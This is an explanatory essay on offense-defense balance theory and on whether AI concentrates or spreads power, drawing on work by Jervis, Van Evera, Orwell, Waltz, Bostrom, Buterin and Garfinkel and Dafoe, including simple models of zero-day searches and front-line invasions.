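# The offense-defense balance and whether AI concentrates or spreads power

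## What is the offense-defense balance, and how could it decide who holds power?

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars use it to compare how hard it is to conquer a country with how hard it is to protect one. Writers on artificial intelligence now also apply it to hacking, engineered disease, drones and surveillance. They often state it as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what the defender spends.

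According to one argument about AI, this ratio strongly affects who holds power. Suppose one government or company has the most capable AI, and many others have AI that is adequate but worse. If defending takes few resources compared with attacking, the others can protect themselves with what they have, and the leader's advantage gives it little power over them. If the reverse is true, their AI can't protect them, and the leader can dictate terms.

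Power is frontier-driven when it goes to whoever has the most capable AI, because being ahead of rivals is what matters. A state would have this kind of power if its AI found flaws in its rivals' software that the rivals' own AI missed. Power is diffuse when many actors share it, because widely available AI is good enough for what they need. A small country would have some of it if it could check its electricity grid's software with a free, openly published model and fix the dangerous flaws before anyone exploited them. Both examples involve searching code for flaws, and which kind of power results depends on whether the second-best model misses any that matter.

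### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the concept its best-known form in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). The paper begins with the security dilemma, a problem states face because no authority stands above them. The steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe. A country that enlarges its army out of fear gives its neighbors a reason to fear it. They arm in turn, and everyone may end up less secure although nobody wanted a war.

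Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether offensive and defensive forces look different from each other, which scholars call distinguishability. A state that builds fortresses reveals something about its intentions because a fortress can't invade a neighbor, whereas a tank division can be used for attack or defense. The situation is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and states can't tell an aggressor's forces from a frightened neighbor's. It is safest when defense has the advantage and aggressors reveal their intentions by the weapons they buy. In the two mixed cases, states have some protection, either from strong defenses or from the warning that an opponent's purchases give them.

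Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranked Jervis's article among the most influential in international relations of the previous 25 years. Its thesis, in his summary, is that whatever makes offensive operations cheaper and more effective tends to intensify security competition.

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) makes the boldest version of that claim. It argues that "war is far more likely when conquest is easy" and lists ten ways this happens. For example, easy conquest tempts even moderate states to expand and pushes insecure ones to seize buffer territory before another state does. It also leads governments to hide more, bargain harder and break agreements sooner, because a lost secret or a violated treaty could destroy them. Van Evera tested the theory on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China, and judged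 that all three cases supported it.

Fearon drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If conquest is easy, losing a war is more likely to mean total defeat, so states should be more careful about starting one. Van Evera granted that this logic seemed sound but replied that history has very few examples of policymakers who reasoned that way. That is a fair reply about past statesmen, but in making it he also concedes that the balance's effect on behavior depends on how people think about it and can't be determined from the technology alone.

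### What the ratio measures

In 1998, Van Evera proposed two measures of the balance. The first is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. The second is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success. The same year, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann expressed the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At a balance of three to one, an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses.

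Definitions of the offense-defense balance differ in which factors they include. Van Evera's combined military technology and doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, defended a much narrower version that covers only technology. The choice matters for AI because even if AI makes it cheaper to break into computers, weak countries may not become easier to dominate, since allies or geography may more than make up the difference.

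Van Evera thought conquering was almost never easier than defending, and he used "offense-dominant" for times when conquest is easier than usual. A ratio of 1.5 to 1 is therefore offense-dominant in his sense, even though the defender still gets more for each dollar.

One of his illustrations comes close to the heart of the AI argument. Imagine that the ratio of forces between two states flips from 2 to 1 in favor of one of them to 2 to 1 in favor of the other. If attackers need a 3 to 1 advantage to win, the change means little, since neither state could conquer the other before or after it. If attackers need only 1.5 to 1, the change means everything. Write *R* for the advantage that an attack requires and *L* for the advantage that the leader actually has. The leader can win when *L* is greater than *R*. (This treats success as a switch that flips at a fixed point. More careful models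 use a contest success function, a formula that gives the expected success of an attack from what each side invests.)

Who is safe therefore depends on the leader's relative strength as well as the balance. A ratio of 3 to 1 protects weaker actors well if the leader is twice as strong as they are, but offers them little protection if the leader is ten times as strong. AI can affect this in two ways. AI that everybody has may change *R* by making attack or defense easier in general, while AI that only one actor has changes *L*. Arguments about whether "AI favors offense" are usually about *R*, while worries about a runaway leader are often about *L*.

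Van Evera also described how a modest advantage could grow when conquest is easy. A state can use what it gains in one conquest to attempt the next, he wrote, and small gains "can open the way to hegemonic dominance." In an invented case, one state has strength 2 and five others have strength 1 each. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, the strong state can conquer nobody. If it needs only 1.5 times, the strong state can take a neighbor. If it absorbs each conquered neighbor's strength without losses, it grows to 3 after the first conquest and 4 after the second, and no single state can stop it. The five could stop it at the outset by acting together, since an attacker would need a strength of 7.5 to overcome their combined 5.

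### First strikes, goals and pairs of actors

A first-strike advantage is the benefit of moving before the opponent does. People often confuse it with the offense-defense balance, but the two are separate. If two countries leave their warplanes unprotected on open runways, whichever side bombs first destroys the other's planes. Moving first is then a great advantage, even if neither country has an army that could occupy the other. A strong state, on the other hand, may be able to overrun a weak neighbor this year or next, whoever fires first, so conquest is easy but moving first brings almost no benefit.

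First-strike advantages are still linked to the offense-defense balance. Van Evera listed larger first-strike advantages among the consequences of easy conquest, because a surprise attack that shifts the ratio of forces is more useful when narrow margins decide wars. But evidence that AI gives an advantage to whoever moves first would not show that it makes conquest easy, because first-strike advantages are a consequence of the balance and not the balance itself.

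A ratio is also meaningless unless we specify what the attacker is trying to achieve. Van Evera restricted "offense" to taking and holding territory, so a raid that destroys a target and withdraws does not count. An AI-assisted attacker might want to copy a rival's files, shut down its electricity for a week, or govern its population for a generation, and there is no reason to expect one ratio to cover all of these. The balance also depends on the form of conflict and the opponents. The same two countries can face one balance at sea and another in their computer networks. Lynn-Jones recommended that scholars stop looking for "the" offense-defense balance, since different balances may exist for the world, for a region and for a particular pair of states.

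### A theory of war put to a new use

The most general prediction of offense-defense theory, as Lynn-Jones described it, is that conflict is more likely when offense has the advantage than when defense does. Scholars have applied the theory to arms races, alliances and the outbreak of the First World War, but none set out to explain who ends up in power. A few have used it to explain the number and size of states, which is much closer to the question of whether AI concentrates or spreads power, though this was a minor part of the research.

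War can break out without concentrating power. Van Evera held that the belief that conquest is easy raises the same ten dangers as the reality. He found that the perceived balance had larger effects than the actual one, and that offense dominance "is more often imagined than real." A false belief can start a war, but a state that attacks because it wrongly expects a quick victory is unlikely to end up ruling its neighbors. The argument about AI therefore requires the actual balance to favor attack, while the theory of war requires only a belief that it does. Power can also become concentrated without war, since a leader whose superiority is obvious to everyone might get its way without fighting.

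Scholars of war also dispute the theory. Lynn-Jones reported that several critics had tested whether the balance explains the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars, and had concluded that it does not. At a conference in September 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter proposed abandoning the theory for lack of evidence. Other critics objected that if the balance includes everything that makes conquest feasible, the claim that easy conquest causes war is nearly true by definition. The AI argument could have the same problem. If "attack is easy" just means "the leader can beat everyone", then the claim that the leader wins when attack is easy tells us nothing new. The ratio has to be based on something that people can examine before the outcome is known.

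Researchers have borrowed the concept anyway. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) applies it to uses of AI that in effect scale up existing capabilities. The fullest political case, though, came from outside academic security studies.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, connected the balance to forms of government in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed "d/acc", in which "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He advised speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that work without a large central authority. His examples were better ventilation and quick vaccines against pandemics, secure hardware and cryptography against hackers, supplies and communications that survive a war, and tools that help the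 public judge what is true.

Buterin's historical evidence is mostly geographic. Switzerland gives its cantons great power and decides major questions by referendum, and he credited its survival partly to shrewd politics and partly to its mountains. Mountains also sheltered the stateless societies of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia. He called the open Eurasian steppe, where invaders meet few obstacles, the exact opposite of a governance utopia. He thought the best conditions make voluntary trade easy and invasion difficult, as in Switzerland and island states.

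Buterin's mechanism is more persuasive than his examples. People who can protect themselves have less need for someone else to protect them. A more secure internet weakens the case for breaking everyone's privacy to catch individual hackers, and faster vaccines weaken the case for coercing people who might spread a disease. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he expected that where defense is hard, there would be a period of war of all against all, followed by "rule by the strongest." He also described how someone could pose as the protector of a frightened public and stay in power permanently, so easy attack can concentrate power through fear as well as conquest.

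The examples are weaker because there are few of them and Buterin chose them to fit. North Korea is also mountainous, and terrain that keeps out invaders protects whatever government is there but doesn't protect citizens from their own rulers. Unlike software, mountains obstruct every invader and never need updating. A network that was secure last year may not be secure against this year's AI, and if only the leader's AI can keep it secure, its defense depends on the leader.

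Buterin saw part of this difficulty. He noted that email providers found ways to fight spam, but running an independent server became so hard as a result that a handful of large companies came to dominate email. Because defense can succeed and still concentrate power, he treated "decentralized" as a separate requirement, and *d/acc* held up Switzerland as the model and rejected the lords and castles of feudal Europe.

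The objection Buterin found most compelling came from critics in the AI safety community, who told him that his program might work over half a century, but that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that. He proposed legal liability in response, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it in advance. If that proved too weak, he favored being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and no one could authorize some chips while stopping others. The design is meant to prevent any single government from controlling the cutoff. It would still centralize control over critical hardware, and including it in a program for spreading power suggests that Buterin did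 not trust defensive technology alone to arrive in time.

### The steps the argument needs

To get from "AI makes attack cheap" to "the leader in AI rules", four things have to be true, and any of them could fail while the others hold. (A leader might also come to dominate by outgrowing everyone economically, without attacking at all, and that would be a different argument.)

1. Attack has to favor the leader in particular. If AI makes attack cheap for everybody, small groups gain the means to hurt large ones, and the result may be general insecurity with nobody in command.
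2. Defense has to depend on a lead. If a model somewhat behind the best can find and close the openings that matter, most actors can protect themselves without winning any race.
3. Retaliation has to fail. A state that cannot keep an attacker out may still deter it by threatening unacceptable harm in return, as nuclear powers do.
4. Victory has to bring control. An attacker that has disabled a country's networks or destroyed its army still has to get the people who live there to do what it wants.

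## Do weapons that favor attackers concentrate power or spread it?

Weapons that favor attackers can concentrate power or spread it, depending on how much they cost. The offense-defense balance leaves this out because it is a ratio. Suppose that stopping a certain kind of attack costs ten times as much as carrying it out. If the attack costs $1,000, millions of people can afford it, so almost anyone can do serious harm. If it costs $10 billion, only a few governments can afford it, and they can threaten everybody else.

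George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) that an age tends toward despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought flintlock muskets helped the American and French revolutions succeed because workshops almost anywhere could make them. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but still cheap and easy to smuggle. He thought every development after that favored the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three in 1945.

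Orwell allowed for exceptions, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it." If a government can cheaply neutralize whatever weapons its subjects can cheaply buy, they are no better off. Whether a weapon helps the weak therefore depends on the offense-defense balance as well as cost, and combining the two gives four cases.

| | Expensive, so few have it | Cheap, so many have it |
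|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers** | Siege artillery: rich states can break down the walls of poorer ones | Engineered pathogen: small groups can do enormous harm but can't govern anyone with it |
| **Helps defenders** | Missile defense: only rich states can buy a shield | Rifle in a defender's hands: a weak population can make occupation costly |

### Artillery and the size of states

The economic historian Richard Bean gave the standard example of expensive offense in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973). He argued that powerful siege guns raised the fixed cost of defending a territory until local rulers could no longer pay it and large states took over. A fixed cost is about the same for a small territory as for a large one, so a king with many taxpayers could bear it more easily than a count with few. Bean cited an estimate that the Spanish crown's revenue rose from 800,000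 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2012), Gennaioli and Voth wrote that Europe had hundreds of statelets in 1500 but only a handful of powerful, centralized states by 1800, and they built a model in which the rising cost of war helps to explain the change.

Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, tested the idea on data for every European state between 1100 and 1790 and found that most of it did not hold. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometers to about 290. Large states were also more likely to disappear than small ones. Among states that had already lasted a century, those at the 75th percentile of size were about a third less likely to survive the next period than those at the 25th. Abramson's explanation is that trading cities had plenty of money to buy cannon and mercenaries. Venice, for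 example, had 60 percent more revenue than France in the fifteenth century.

This undermines Bean's claim about size more than Orwell's claim about cost. Expensive weapons still went to whoever could pay for them, but for several centuries some of the biggest buyers were cities.

Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, objected that Abramson had measured states without linking their growth to particular wars. They matched border changes to conflicts from 1490 to 1790 and found that war contributed heavily to the great powers' expansion, but they found little support for conquest alone as the driver. In their account, winners used the resources they gained to fight more wars. Sweden extracted so much from the German lands it occupied in the Thirty Years' War that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. Alliances, difficult terrain and rivals who copied successful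 armies kept this cycle from producing a single empire.

The two findings are compatible. In Abramson's data, the average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790 while the median state shrank, because a few states grew enormously and small states survived around them. The largest states matter more than the median for the question of who holds power, so Cederman and colleagues' result is more relevant. Neither study isolates the effect of artillery from other changes in those centuries, such as those in taxation and professional armies. There is good evidence that expensive war helped the great powers grow, but much weaker evidence that cannon in particular did.

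### Pathogens, rifles and missile shields

An engineered pathogen could greatly reduce the resources needed for an attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year and produce an agent that can kill billions after a single release (*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019). Such a team would have more destructive capacity than most armies in history, but it could not occupy territory. How close AI brings anyone to producing such an agent is disputed.

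Rifles show how a cheap weapon can protect people. Orwell's examples were the Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and Tibetans, who fought for their independence with rifles and sometimes won. Their opponents had rifles too, but an occupying army has to move through a country and hold it, while the people who live there can shoot from cover and choose when to fight. This advantage was limited, and several of the peoples on Orwell's list eventually lost.

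A missile shield would be a defensive technology that concentrates power. Only rich states could afford one, and a state whose shield worked could threaten its rivals without fearing their response. Cost has so far prevented this. In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment scholars noted that an attacker can add decoys for less than a defender spends on the interceptors to shoot them down.

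### Why nuclear weapons made their owners more equal

Nuclear weapons have protected weaker states that own them from stronger states that own more. They resemble siege artillery in that they are expensive and no defense reliably stops them, but siege guns helped strong states absorb weak ones.

Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) distinguished two ways to discourage an attack. A state can build defenses so strong that the attack would probably fail, which other scholars call deterrence by denial. Or it can threaten unacceptable harm in return, which is deterrence by punishment and the only kind Waltz himself called deterrence. A state that relies on punishment needs only enough surviving weapons to destroy some of the attacker's cities, even if it can't protect any of its own.

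That number is small. *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* (Forsyth, 2012) estimates that one 300-kiloton weapon detonated above Trafalgar Square on a workday would kill about 240,000 people. Suppose one country has 200 warheads, its rival has 5,000, and the rival's surprise attack destroys 95 percent of the 200. The remaining ten could still destroy ten of the rival's cities, and the rival's larger arsenal would not protect its people.

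If retaliation is certain, attacking makes sense only when what the attacker hopes to gain is greater than the harm the defender's surviving warheads would do. That harm rises steeply with the first few warheads and then flattens out, because later ones hit a country that is already ruined. The two superpowers had 70,000 warheads between them in 1986, and the last 60,000 added little to either side's safety. Waltz later wrote, in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, that the United States still had far more warheads than deterrence requires.

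Waltz also explained why a lead in missile quality matters so little. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its longer-range guns made older battleships obsolete, because battleships fight each other. Missiles don't, so a better American missile left the Soviet ones just as able to destroy American cities. In any technology, a lead matters most when the leader's tools have to defeat the rival's, and much less when each side can hurt the other directly.

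The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. No other country could stop a nuclear attack or answer in kind, yet the United States gained little from this advantage. During those years the Soviet Union consolidated communist rule across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a preemptive strike, and that they didn't want another war or a reputation as the aggressor.

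The restraint is more striking because the monopoly was expected to be short. Orwell reported a consensus in 1945 that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years. Waltz observed that a state about to lose its advantage may be tempted to strike while it still can, but the United States did not strike. This is only one case, though, and it involves an elected government that had just finished a world war, so it tells us little about what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly.

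Nuclear weapons still limit how much leverage a richer country has over a poorer one. Winter-Levy said that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited leverage on issues that Russia cares about enough to risk escalation. He said these contests depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves". Nuclear weapons protect a country only as long as some of them would survive a first strike, and AI might change whether they would.

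### Are nuclear weapons offensive or defensive?

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons favor offense or defense. Jervis and Waltz concluded that their effects favor the defender, although they look like the most offense-dominant weapons ever made because no shield stops them. In a later article, Jervis reasoned that neither side could win an all-out war because neither could protect itself. Even though the defender can't protect itself, it has the advantage in practice if conquest would ruin the conqueror.

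The disagreement mostly disappears once we specify the attacker's goal. Nuclear weapons give an overwhelming advantage to an attacker that wants to destroy a city, but an attacker that wants to take over a nuclear-armed country and profit from it has almost no chance. Van Evera defines offense in terms of taking territory, so by his definition nuclear weapons favor defense. In the argument about power, the relevant goal is usually control.

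Nuclear weapons also equalize states only in a narrow sense. Waltz thought that great powers owed their position to immense resources of every kind, and he did not expect the spread of the bomb to create new ones. Walt, in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, pointed out that the United States has a very secure deterrent and still pays for a large navy, air force and army because it considers them essential to its security. The bomb protects a state's survival much better than it advances its other interests, and even that protection may not last. In a debate reviewed in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, Waltz held that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero," while Scott Sagan expected deterrence to break down eventually, perhaps between India and Pakistan.

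Most countries never got even this much. Only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom was writing, partly because of treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. Orwell had foreseen this division. He thought the bomb's owners, unable to conquer one another, would tacitly agree never to use it among themselves and would reserve it, or the threat of it, for people who could not retaliate. He was too pessimistic about those people, since the colonial empires broke up within a few decades. But he was right that the bomb would equalize only its owners, and that equality between governments does not help the people they rule.

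### How cheap weapons could lead to central control

Orwell also thought that if the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have plunged the world into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralized police state. Bostrom considered nearly the same scenario and concluded that it would lead to a police state.

Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method. No government could remove all the glass, metal and batteries, and punishment would not deter everyone. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city whatever the consequences, which in a world of eight billion is more than 8,000 people.

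His vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes the example. It holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve the most serious global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people want mass destruction. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

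If small groups could do this much damage, Bostrom argued, only extremely effective policing could stop them. He described a system in which everyone wears a device around their neck that continuously records sound and video, AI flags suspicious behavior, and officers review it. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. One country that refused to take part could endanger all the others, so some authority would also have to be able to compel governments. For the purposes of his hypothesis, he wrote, a single superpower could fill that role if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

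Power would become concentrated here through fear, as Buterin also warned, rather than conquest. Bostrom did not endorse this outcome. He said it was an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also acknowledged that such a system could entrench despots and that a captured world government might never allow alternatives.

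An online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, applied the argument to AI. It proposed that the United States and China monopolize the most advanced systems before falling costs put devastating weapons within everyone's reach. It rejected Buterin's program of decentralized defense, arguing that defenders would have to stop every such weapon, while an attacker needs only one to get through. It also predicted that most people would live well under the monopoly, because AI would create so much wealth that even rulers who were only slightly altruistic could afford to be generous.

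A commenter replied that people also have an urge to dominate, and that the powerful exploited the masses until firearms let a peasant kill a knight. On this view, ordinary people have political power because they can threaten those above them, so cheap offensive weapons are good. The commenter gave the example of North Korea, where the government can deter the United States with nuclear weapons but citizens have nothing comparable to use against the government.

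The reply works well for rifles but badly for pathogens. Bringing down a state with rifles takes thousands of people who agree to fight, so rifles give power to people whose grievances are widely shared. A single willing group could use a pathogen to kill billions, including the people who share its grievance. Whether a weapon that favors attackers protects the public therefore depends on how many people must act together to use it and whether they can aim it.

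Others doubted that the danger is growing. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, said he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend either. Sandberg calculated that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and noted that the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also worried about basing policy on extreme and improbable cases. The lack of a clear trend is a good reason to reject the claim that the world has been getting steadily more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently bad discovery.

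Surveillance might also create enemies. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argued that totalitarian rule produces many of the people who want to destroy civilization. He named the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution, and he recommended mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. The effect is plausible, but a novel is poor evidence of its size. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 percent, because some weapons would need just one user. If so, a surveillance state that doubled their number might not increase the risk much either, provided its surveillance worked.

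That condition is hard to meet. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that surveillance is less effective if it doesn't cover the whole world, that democratic global surveillance would be very hard to achieve, and that undemocratic global surveillance could make totalitarian rule permanent. This is the most serious objection because it applies even if Bostrom is right about the weapons.

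Bostrom also suggested narrower measures to keep dangerous weapons expensive. A few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people could not buy the machines themselves. Scientists could avoid research on enriching uranium with lasers, which might let a state or group make bomb material with less energy and a smaller plant. These steps are far less intrusive than putting a camera on everyone. But if attackers still have the advantage, keeping the weapon expensive limits it to the few who can afford it, which is the situation Orwell associated with despotism.

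## Does defense need the best AI or only good enough AI?

Good enough AI can protect a defender if attackers have a limited number of ways in and the defender's AI can close them all. If the number isn't limited, or if the leader's AI can find ways in that the defender's can't, the defender has to keep pace with the leader. Economists compare such situations using contest success functions.

### When only the ratio counts

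The most widely used of these formulas depends on the ratio between the two sides:

*P* = *A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *D*ᵐ)

*P* is the probability that the attack succeeds, *A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests, and *m* sets how decisive an advantage in investment is. An attacker that invests three times as much as the defender wins 75 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 90 percent when *m* is 2. The odds are the same whether the attacker spends three million dollars against one million or three billion against one billion. In this kind of contest, whether a defender's AI is good enough therefore depends on what the attacker invests, and a defender that spends ten times more is no safer if the attacker does the same.

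The exponent *m* determines how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. An attacker with a 10 percent edge wins about 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 72 percent when *m* is 10, and 99 percent when *m* is 50. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that Lanchester's equations of military combat are the limiting case, in which *m* is infinite and the larger force always wins. Anyone who expects the actor with the best AI to dominate after even a short lead is in effect assuming a very high *m*.

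One way to derive the ratio formula is to assume that each side makes many independent attempts and the best single attempt wins. A side that makes three quarters of the attempts has a three-in-four chance of making the best one, as the formula gives when *m* equals 1. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes a derivation along these lines. This derivation suits a race to design the better fighter jet, where the second-best design loses.

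The model can also favor the defender by giving its investment extra weight. If each defending dollar counts three times as much as an attacking one and *m* is 1, an attacker that spends three times as much as the defender has an even chance of winning. An attacker that spends 30 times as much still wins 91 percent of the time. The extra weight makes defense cheaper, but a rich enough attacker can always overcome it.

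Hirshleifer proposed a formula based on the difference between the two sides instead:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*D* − *A*)))

The constant *k* plays the same role as *m*. If *k* is 0.04, an attacker with 30 units wins 69 percent of the time against a defender with 10. If both sides grow tenfold, to 300 and 100, the attacker wins almost every time. The difference formula is therefore worse for weaker actors than the ratio formula, since their chance of winning falls even when they grow as fast as the leader. However, it gives a side that invests nothing some chance of success, while the ratio formula gives it none. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula suited conflicts with places to hide, poor information and victors who tire, and the ratio formula suited open battlefields where both sides are well informed.

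Little evidence exists to settle which formula is right. Hwang wrote that there was no consensus and estimated both formulas from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. According to Jia and Skaperdas, the ratio formula fit the seventeenth-century wars. They also reviewed work by Rotte and Schmidt, who analyzed battles since 1600 and found that better leadership raised an attacker's chance of victory by about 45 percentage points, while adding one to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised it by only about 5. The effect of leadership may be inflated because the historians who rated the commanders knew who had won. These studies don't provide a value of *m* for AI.

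### When the number of flaws is limited

Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the offense-defense balance can change as both sides invest more, even if their investments grow in proportion. People who describe a balance as "three to one" often assume instead that overcoming twice the defenses always takes exactly twice the attacking force.

Their clearest example is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows of and the defender does not. Suppose the defender's software has *N* flaws, both sides search at random, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. An attacker with effort *A* finds *A* flaws, or all *N* if *A* is larger than *N*. A defender with effort *D* finds *D* flaws and fixes them, which leaves a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* open. Because the two searches are independent, the same fraction of the attacker's finds still work. The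 expected number of zero-days is therefore

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. With 100 flaws and an effort of 20 on each side, the attacker finds 20 flaws. The defender has fixed a fifth of all the flaws, so 16 of the attacker's 20 still work.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is equal | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is triple |
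|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 48 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both start searching harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because it finds many that the defender has missed. Eventually, more searching by both sides helps the defender, because few missed flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It ends in saturation, when the defender covers every route of attack and the attacker gains nothing by spending more.

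An attacker's lead matters less as the defender's effort grows. An attacker that triples its effort finds three times as many zero-days when the defender's effort is 20 and twice as many when it is 50. At 90, the attacker finds only one more, because equal effort would already have found nearly every vulnerability. At 100, it finds no more.

In this model, AI that finds flaws more efficiently has the same effect as more effort by both sides. The same technology could therefore help attackers for some years and defenders after that. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect ambiguous.

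An attacker may not need many zero-days. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four in the Windows operating system. Suppose one is enough. Then an attacker whose effort is only 10 can expect to find one that works against a defender whose effort is 90. Until the defender gets very close to saturation, even much weaker attackers can get in, and the leader, with its extra effort, finds more ways in than it needs. So nobody is secure, and the leader has little special power over the rest.

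### Armies on a front

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of ten points along the front. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates its force on as few points as it can, but neither side can usefully put more than 1 unit at a single point, because crowded troops get in one another's way and are easy targets for artillery. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there.

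If each side has 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 at each of ten points. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses twice what the defender has there, and gets 0.8 through. With 2 units each, the attacker gets 0.6 through at each of two points, or 1.2 in total. With 4 units each, it gets 0.2 through at each of four points, or 0.8 in total. With 5 units each, the defender has 0.5 at every point and nothing gets through. Even an attacker with 50 units would fail against that defender, because it can't send more than 1 unit to any one point.

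The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart had already argued that a defender needs a minimum number of troops for the length of its front, and that with fewer, an attacker can concentrate on the gaps. Stephen Biddle and colleagues later built a much more complex model, with several dozen parameters, in which the attacker also had the advantage at low force levels and the defender at high ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border. France didn't extend the line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. Nobody can check this, so the case for the pattern rests more on logic than on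 historical evidence. All of these models also assume that space on the front is limited.

### What saturation requires

Garfinkel and Dafoe listed four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, although it can also occur without them.

1. An attack fails wherever the defender has full coverage (local defense superiority). A flaw that the defender has fixed is useless to the attacker.
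2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point (defensive saturation).
3. With less investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does, and to succeed there (gap exploitation).
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere (aggregative success).

The second condition can fail for physical reasons. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path a missile might take, though they thought drones might be able to saturate the air around a target.

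A leader with better technology can also break the first condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not consider this case, but their invasion model can illustrate it. Suppose the leader's AI makes its troops so effective that they can break through a force almost twice as large. Even if the defender puts the maximum of 1 unit at all ten points, half of a full-strength attack gets through at each. The defender has nowhere useful to put more troops, so spending more would not help.

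### Flaws that only the leader's AI can find

In the zero-day model, one side can search harder than the other, but both can find the same flaws. An extension that is not in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper keeps the 100 flaws that either side can find and adds 30 that only the leader's AI can find.

The defender can still find and fix the original 100, which leaves nothing for an attacker whose AI is no better than the defender's. A leader that searches thoroughly has 30 zero-days, and it would still have 30 if the defender spent ten times as much. Only the leader can still attack, so the remaining power is entirely frontier-driven. In the original model, the defender could make up for the leader's greater effort by searching more, but here it needs a better AI or some other form of protection.

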